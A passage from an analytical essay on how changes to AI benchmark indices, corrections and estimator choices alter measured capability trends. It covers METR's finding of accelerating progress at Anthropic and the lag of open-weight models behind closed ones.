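| Claude Fable 5 | 62 | 50 | −12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 | −14 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 53 | −8 |

These scores are rounded, so each change could be off by up to a point. A constant drop of about 13 points just about fits the first four models, but not GPT-6 Astra. The ranking also changed. On version 4.1.1, Astra was tied with GPT-5.6 Sol and behind the three Claude models, but on version 4.3 it scored above two of the Claude models and tied with the third.

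If Astra had never taken the new tests, an analyst might have linked the versions using the other four models' average drop of 12.75. That would have put Astra at about 48, almost 5 points below its actual score. Including Astra changes the average drop to 11.8, so one unusual model noticeably affects the conversion for every model.

The benchmark results in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) help explain the exception. On version 4.3, Astra is 6 points ahead of Sol. Its 19-point lead on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has a 10% weight, accounts for 1.9 of those points. AutomationBench-AA and GDP.pdf add about 0.4 each, and a 90-point Elo lead on AA-Briefcase adds about 0.7, if Elo was converted then as it is now. So tests that weren't in version 4.1.1 account for about 3.4 points. Most of the rest comes from AA-Omniscience, where Astra gives false answers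 much less often than Sol. That benchmark was already in the index, but its weight rose from 12% to 15%.

Measured progress from Sol to Astra was therefore zero on version 4.1.1, 4 points on version 4.2 and 6 points on version 4.3, all within about a week. All three figures could be right, because each version measures a different mix of abilities. Artificial Analysis made the changes in the same week it first scored Astra, but it had been planning them for months, so there is little reason to suspect it chose them to suit one model. Announcing a timetable in advance would make that easier for outsiders to verify.

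One model's scores show how quickly the scale moves. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 64.9 when it came out on 9 June. A week later, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 60 on version 4.1 of the scale. It then scored 62 on version 4.1.1 and 50 on version 4.3. Someone who plotted these scores by date, without the versions, would conclude that the model had lost almost a quarter of its ability in three months.

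Linking all the versions with constant shifts can also produce impossible scores. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reports that the top models scored 73 before version 4.0 and 50 or below after it, a drop of at least 23 points. If Fable 5 is used for the later links, converting a version 4.3 score to the scale before version 4.0 means adding 12 points, subtracting 2, then adding 5 and 23. Fable 5.1's 53 becomes 91, and a model 10 points better would get 101 on a scale that ends at 100. The old tests would have saturated long before then, which a constant shift doesn't account for.

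### Corrections to FrontierMath and the ECI

How to link old scores to new ones depends on the kind of error that was corrected. Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath in 2026 after finding errors in 42% of its problems. Suppose, as an extreme case, that every faulty problem had a wrong answer key that rejected correct solutions. A model able to solve every problem would have scored 58%, and one able to solve a tenth of the problems, spread evenly across faulty and sound ones, would have scored 5.8%. The correction would raise the first score by 42 points and the second by 4.2. Dividing every old score by 0.58 would therefore put it on the corrected scale, whereas adding a constant would be badly wrong.

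Real errors are more varied. An ambiguous question might confuse some models and not others, and a leaked or overly easy answer would raise scores instead of lowering them. If only the answer key was wrong, the evaluator can regrade stored answers, but if the question changed, the models have to answer the new version.

A joint fit such as the ECI links tests through the models they share, so it can treat a corrected benchmark as a new one, with its own difficulty and slope. Each edition also recomputes all past values, which keeps models comparable within an edition. But Epoch AI warns that a model's value may shift slightly between editions even if its own data haven't changed.

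The anchors are one way this can happen. Let C be a model's capability on the raw scale, and let S and G be the raw capabilities of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Then:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − S) / (G − S)

In Ho and colleagues' original fit, G − S was 0.84. Suppose new benchmark results raise GPT-5's raw capability by 0.05 and leave that of the other models unchanged. GPT-5's score stays at 150 by definition, so other models' scores change instead. In June, Leodex's news summary *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* gave Fable 5 an ECI of 161 and GPT-5.5 Pro 159. This hypothetical change would lower those scores to about 159.3 and 157.4.

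The gap between the two models would hardly change, but Fable 5's value would fall by 1.7 points, nearly as much as its lead. Every distance on the scale would shrink by about 6%, so a trend of 14 points a year would become 13.2. A reader who compared the older model's ECI from one edition with the newer model's from the next would mix this change of scale with real progress.

The same risk arises when comparing values from before and after Epoch AI's change to a Bayesian fit. Only two anchor models link the editions, both well below today's best, so two editions can still give different values for every other model. Taking all the values from one edition avoids the problem, and this is possible because Epoch AI recalculates the values for older models as well as new ones.

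### Forecasts and thresholds tied to a named measure

A forecasting question about a published index may have no clear answer unless it specifies the version of the index. Suppose someone had asked in August whether any model would score at least 65 on the Intelligence Index by the end of September. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66 on 1 September, so the answer was yes. If the model had come out ten days later, its first published score would have been 53 under the new version, and the answer would have been no.

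Policies have the same weakness. A rule requiring extra safeguards for any model that scores 60 or more would have covered all five models in the table above on version 4.1.1 and none of them on version 4.3. Lowering the threshold to 47.25, by the average drop of the first four models, would cover most of them again. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 61 on the old version, would narrowly miss the new threshold with 47.

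The rules should therefore say in advance:

- which version counts, and whose measurement of it
- whether to use the first published figure or the latest corrected one
- what happens if the organisation stops testing models or retires the measure

Which version of an estimate should count depends on its purpose. Using the first published figure settles a forecast for good, even if someone later finds a mistake. For a safety threshold, corrections should count, because ignoring a known mistake could leave a dangerous model without safeguards. If the estimator is redesigned, the regulator should set a new threshold instead of converting the old one, because the new mix of tests may no longer measure the danger that the threshold was meant to catch.

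If a regulator does convert a threshold, it should allow for the error that each link adds. In the earlier example, with a threshold of 120 and an estimator with a standard deviation of 2, a developer should act once the reading reaches about 118.3. Three links with a standard deviation of 2 each raise the total to √(4 + 12) = 4, so the developer should act at about 116.6.

Metaculus, a forecasting site, has a long-running question on when a "weakly general" AI system will arrive, and its rules cover several of these points. One condition is a score on the math section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam. The rules specify an exam from about 2015 to 2020, so the College Board's later move to a shorter digital exam doesn't affect the question. Another condition names Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, but allows a comparable dataset. A third requires a system that could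 pass the kind of Turing test that would win the Loebner Silver Prize. That contest last took place in 2019, but the condition doesn't require it to be held again.

This flexibility means that someone must decide which dataset is comparable and what kind of Turing test would have won, so forecasters may be predicting that person's judgement as well as the progress of AI. A rule that names one replacement, or cancels the question if the measure disappears, leaves less to argue about.

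## How much measured progress depends on the estimator

Two disputes from 2026 test the four ways of handling disagreement in practice. One is about whether AI progress has accelerated. The other is about how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail closed models, which stay on their developers' servers. In both, several organisations measured many of the same models and published different figures.

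### Epoch AI's comparison of four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change of pace in the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, and two indices that Epoch AI built for the purpose. One index combines results from several mathematics benchmarks, including FrontierMath, and the other uses WeirdML V2, a version of the machine-learning benchmark described earlier. Epoch AI fitted both indices with item response theory, using results on individual questions instead of one score per benchmark.

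Judging by eye whether a chart bends is risky, so Epoch AI compared eight curves by how well each predicted results that weren't used to fit it. The simplest was a straight line. Another could bend once, and a third used separate lines for reasoning models and all others. The other five curved upwards, and the most extreme was a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date.

Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, measured its errors on later models, then repeated the process with one more observation. For the ECI, the first forecasts used only data up to June 2024. The main score was the typical error over the following six months, a period Epoch AI chose in advance. It also dropped observations to check whether the best-scoring curve depended on any one model.

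The choice of data can also create a false acceleration. If companies start releasing models more often, a chart of record-setting models has more steps, which can look like faster progress. Epoch AI therefore prepared the data in four ways, including by drawing straight lines between successive records, and its main conclusions held in all four.

On three of the measures, the pair of lines predicted best overall. Reasoning models started higher than the earlier trend implied and then improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best, with no sign of acceleration.

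A one-time jump can be mistaken for faster growth in a forecast. Suppose an index rises by 10 points a year, apart from a single extra gain of 6 points when a new training method arrives. It gains 26 points over the two years around the jump, and a forecaster who extended that rate of 13 a year would predict too much progress. Epoch AI found a steeper slope as well as a jump, so the speed-up was not only a one-off. But several of the upward curves predicted almost as well as the two lines, and Epoch AI concludes that it can't determine a growth rate.

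Three of the four measures show a speed-up, but they overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds. The ECI and the mathematics index both use FrontierMath, and METR's tasks are mostly programming. Epoch AI points out that all three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. WeirdML V2 is also a programming benchmark, but it allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on working under those limits. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real acceleration. Averaging the four measures equally would give a milder speed-up that matches none of them.

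The date of the change is also uncertain. Ho and colleagues date the bend to April 2024, several months before the first reasoning models. If that date is right, reasoning models can't have caused the bend, but the data may be too noisy to date it that precisely. Epoch AI also notes that developers increased both reinforcement learning and the computing power used per question at around the same time, so "reasoning models" is shorthand for several changes.

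### METR's doubling times

METR's time horizons give a range of answers even though one organisation produced them all. In January, METR estimated the doubling time of the 50% time horizon from three starting dates. The last column converts each figure into growth per year:

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
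| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The trend gets steeper when older models are excluded, which suggests that progress is accelerating. Any single rate therefore depends heavily on the starting date. Later estimates of the doubling time, including those from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, are about four months, or eightfold growth a year. That is faster than the long-run trend but slower than METR's figure for models since 2024.

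METR's March correction explains little of the difference. Subtracting the 0.3 doublings calculated earlier from the growth over 21 months would lengthen the doubling time only from 89 days to about 93.

The choice of success rate matters more. The UK institute's figure is for METR's 80% time horizon, which has recently grown more slowly than the 50% one. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a forum post on the January figures, saw almost no growth in the 80% horizon after GPT-4, then a rapid rise as developers scaled up reinforcement learning, then a return to the earlier slope after o3. On that reading, the acceleration was a temporary catch-up. The 50% horizon shows no such clear slowdown, although METR calculates both from the same test runs.

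Noise may also have inflated the latest 50% estimates. Lee notes that Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier. But if GPT-5.2's horizon was six hours, the interval for Opus 4.6 (5 to 66 hours) allows anything from a slight decline to about 3.5 doublings. The true uncertainty is somewhat smaller because the two estimates share some errors. METR's David Rein still warned readers that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

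### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The 2024 speed-up is fairly well established on tasks that software can check. It is harder to tell whether progress sped up again after late 2025, because the strongest models are too capable for METR's task suite to measure well. To investigate this question, METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings on 5 November, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and conducted about 15 interviews with key staff.

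METR's main published figure is that scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic appears to have made as much benchmark progress in the past year as it did between October 2023 and October 2025.

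Anthropic computes the AECI itself and can include models it has not released. Epoch AI's public ECI covers models from many developers, and outsiders can download the data behind it. METR's figure describes how fast one company's models are improving, while the usual ECI trend tracks the best model from any company.

The public ECI has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, without an obvious change of pace in October 2025. Zvi accepts that the public models alone could suggest a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and no other acceleration, but he thinks the internal models rule out that reading. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, which describes the model's capabilities and risks, had put the acceleration at 1.7. METR's figure is higher because METR added newer unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports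 that three of the unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October.

Including Anthropic's unreleased models makes sense for measuring how fast Anthropic can build better AI. A measure of how fast publicly available AI is improving should exclude them until Anthropic releases them. A trend that switches between including and excluding them can exaggerate progress.

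Dates could cause a similar problem, because a model finishes training some time before its release. If an analyst dated public models by release and unreleased ones by the end of training, the newest models would seem to have arrived too early. Over a year, dating the last model less than six weeks too early would be enough to raise an estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. This error is hypothetical, and METR is not known to have made it.

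METR's overall judgement is less precise than its estimate from the index. It thinks Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The wider range allows for doubts about the index itself, which a confidence interval calculated from the index can't capture.

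uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German republication of METR's summary, lists errors that could go either way. The AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, so it may exaggerate the acceleration. Anthropic's growth in the earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would have the same effect. If the company's normal pace was 25% faster than the baseline METR used, for instance, the acceleration would be about 1.5 instead of 1.9. On the other side, some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, and the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's practical effects.

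Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure. In informal Slack polls, those using the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, on average. METR treats this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a speedup for one person is not the same as a speedup for the whole company. The figures can still be consistent. If AI made half of the company's work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, all of the work would take 0.5 + 0.5 / 12, or about 54%, of the original time, so the company would work about 1.8 times as fast overall.

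METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. According to Infobae, METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty.

Outsiders can check very little of this. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could publish its general conclusions freely, but it says the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Scripps News reports that the redactions also limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates, and that METR's own team disagreed on some points.

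Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

METR's surprise at the result makes it more credible, because it suggests that METR probably didn't just find what it was looking for. According to Zvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. But outsiders don't have the underlying scores, so they can't refit the index with a different curve or leave out suspect benchmarks, which researchers have done with the public ECI.

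### A threshold of twice the earlier pace

Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards once its progress is more than twice as fast as before. METR's estimate of 1.9 is below that threshold, so a rule based on the point estimate would not require the safeguards. The rule derived earlier instead uses the probability that the true speedup is above the threshold.

METR's interval stretches further above 1.9 than below it. A rough calculation, which is not METR's, takes 1.9 as the median and treats the upper half of the distribution as lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the acceleration follows a normal curve. The upper end of a 95% interval is 1.96 standard deviations above the centre, so:

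standard deviation = ln(2.8 / 1.9) / 1.96 ≈ 0.198

On a log scale, the threshold of 2 is ln(2 / 1.9), or about 0.051, above the centre. That is 0.26 standard deviations, so there is about a 40% chance that the true acceleration is greater than 2.

If failing to add needed safeguards is four times as bad as adding unnecessary ones, the cut-off is 20% and the developer should act. It should hold back only if adding unnecessary safeguards is at least two-thirds as bad as failing to add needed ones.

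The choice of models also affects the probability. With the system card's estimate of 1.7 and the same relative uncertainty, the chance of exceeding 2 is about 21%, which barely meets the 20% cut-off. Adding newer unreleased models nearly doubles the probability. METR's broader judgement, which centres on a doubling, would make it about 50%.

Zvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic appears to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models. McCandlish says Anthropic's forthcoming report will explain where the company stands under that policy.

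### Stable rankings and unstable trends

People often defend an index by removing some benchmarks and showing that the ranking of models hardly changes. This is a good defence of using the index to choose a model, but a poor one of using it to measure acceleration.

Suppose three models come out a year apart. One version of an index scores them 100, 110 and 130, and another scores them 100, 120 and 130. Both versions put the models in the same order, so the rank correlation is 1. But the yearly gain doubles from 10 to 20 points in the first version and halves from 20 to 10 in the second.

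In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) tested this problem with real data while measuring how fast AI is getting cheaper. Developers often release a better model at about the same price as the old one, so tracking the price of each existing model misses most of the improvement. Zhu instead estimated how the price of a given level of capability changed, using a capability scale much like the ECI, fitted to 782 models and 64 benchmarks.

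Ten of the benchmarks link older models with newer ones. Zhu could test nine of them for signs that they worked differently for models released in different years, and found such signs in six. One would expect this if newer models had seen the answers during training, but models from different years also differ in other ways.

Zhu then refitted the scale without those six benchmarks. Across 496 models, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.998 with the old one, but the estimated fall in prices was slower. The table gives the annual fall from January 2025 to July 2026 in log points, a unit in which 0.51 means a fall of about 40% and 0.34 a fall of about 29%:

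| Treatment of uncertainty in capability | All ten linking benchmarks | Without the six | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws from each model's plausible range | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.17 (−0.32 to 0.67) |
| Uncertain estimates pulled towards a typical value | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.40 (0.23 to 0.59) |
| Best estimates treated as exact | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.51 (0.30 to 0.74) |

Zhu chose the random draws before seeing any results, and with that method the difference could be zero. The draws also weaken the estimated link between capability and price, because they ignore the price data. With the other two methods the difference is clear, but Zhu doesn't know which of the three is correct. The first version of the paper presented a difference of 0.49 as its main result, with more certainty than the later analysis supports.

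That first version also had a problem linking prices from different sources. It put the overall fall in prices at 0.73 log points a year because it included August 2026, the only month whose prices came from live web pages instead of archived ones. Among the 203 models with prices in both July and August, the median change was zero. The apparent fall in August came from the change of source, and the later version ends in July.

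In Zhu's results, removing the six suspect benchmarks changed the price trend much more than the average gain in capability. When best estimates are treated as exact, the removal roughly halved the extra price that goes with an extra unit of capability. But the average capability of the models on sale rose by 1.48 standard deviations with all ten benchmarks and by 1.55 without the six. This small difference fits with Ho and colleagues' finding that the long-run trend in their index persisted when they dropped benchmarks at random. The estimated timing of progress could still change even if the average gain stays steady, as in the example of the three models.

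### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The gap between open and closed models matters because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards. Governments can use the gap to estimate how long they have between the release of a closed model with a dangerous ability and the release of an open model with the same ability.

In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026), Epoch AI used its general index and found that the best open models since January had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Two government bodies estimated the gap from their own tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking skills, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a wider range of abilities. CAISI compared Chinese models with American ones, but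 its results are relevant because the Chinese models it tested were among the strongest open-weight models.

Most of the estimates below come from finding a closed model of similar ability and counting the months between the two releases:

| Source | Open model | Tasks | Similar closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson | Best since January 2026 | ECI benchmarks | Varies | 4 months |
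| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long cyber exercises | Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | All domains | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | All domains | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| DeepSeek's own figures | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks DeepSeek chose | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | 2 months |

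The choice of tasks explains much of the spread. AISI's gap for GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was three months longer on long exercises than on short cyber tasks. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the gap was two months longer for overall ability than for cyber alone. The choice of evaluator made no difference in the one close comparison available, where CAISI and AISI both matched GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.6 on cyber, although AISI did so only for short tasks.

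The estimates disagree most over DeepSeek V4 Pro, by six months. DeepSeek chose benchmarks on which its model seemed nearly as good as the leading American models, whereas CAISI committed to its set of tests before seeing the results. On GPQA Diamond, DeepSeek's model scored 90% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a private test in which models translate software into another programming language, they scored 44% and 60%. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA Diamond score, so a faulty setup is unlikely to explain the difference. DeepSeek may have selected favourable benchmarks, its model may have learned from public tests, or the model may be worse at the kind of work CAISI added.

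Differences in method explain some of the rest. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind in May and GLM-5.2 six months behind in July, but part of this apparent two-month gain may come from a change in the mix of tests. The May assessment gave a fifth of the weight to abstract reasoning, on which DeepSeek's model did badly, and the July one left it out. On the seven benchmarks that CAISI ran in full on both models, GLM-5.2's average lead was less than one percentage point. Its lead was larger on a set of hacking challenges, where it scored 39% against an estimated 32% for DeepSeek's model.

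The measured gap in months also depends on how scores are converted. Edwards and Emberson put the average gap at 8 ECI points, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out about eight months apart. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take about seven months, not four. An 8-point gap would equal four months only if closed models gained 24 points a year, a rate that large jumps such as Claude Mythos Preview's could produce for a while. Both conversions are valid, but they measure different things. The four-month figure is how long ago closed models were at the open models' level, and the seven-month figure estimates how long open models would need to catch up at the usual pace if closed models stopped improving.

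The sources even disagree about the direction of change. Epoch AI's estimate of how far open models lag rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, while AISI's fell from between six and ten months to between four and seven. Open models may have gained ground in hacking while falling slightly further behind overall, but the results may also differ because the two organisations covered different periods and models.

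For a government worried about cyberattacks, AISI's estimates are more relevant than the general index. The four-month figure applies if the main concern is short, separate hacking tasks, and the seven-month figure applies if it is an attack that takes many steps. Both are measured from the closed model's public release. If the developer had already been using the model internally for two months, the ability would have existed for six or nine months before an open model matched it.
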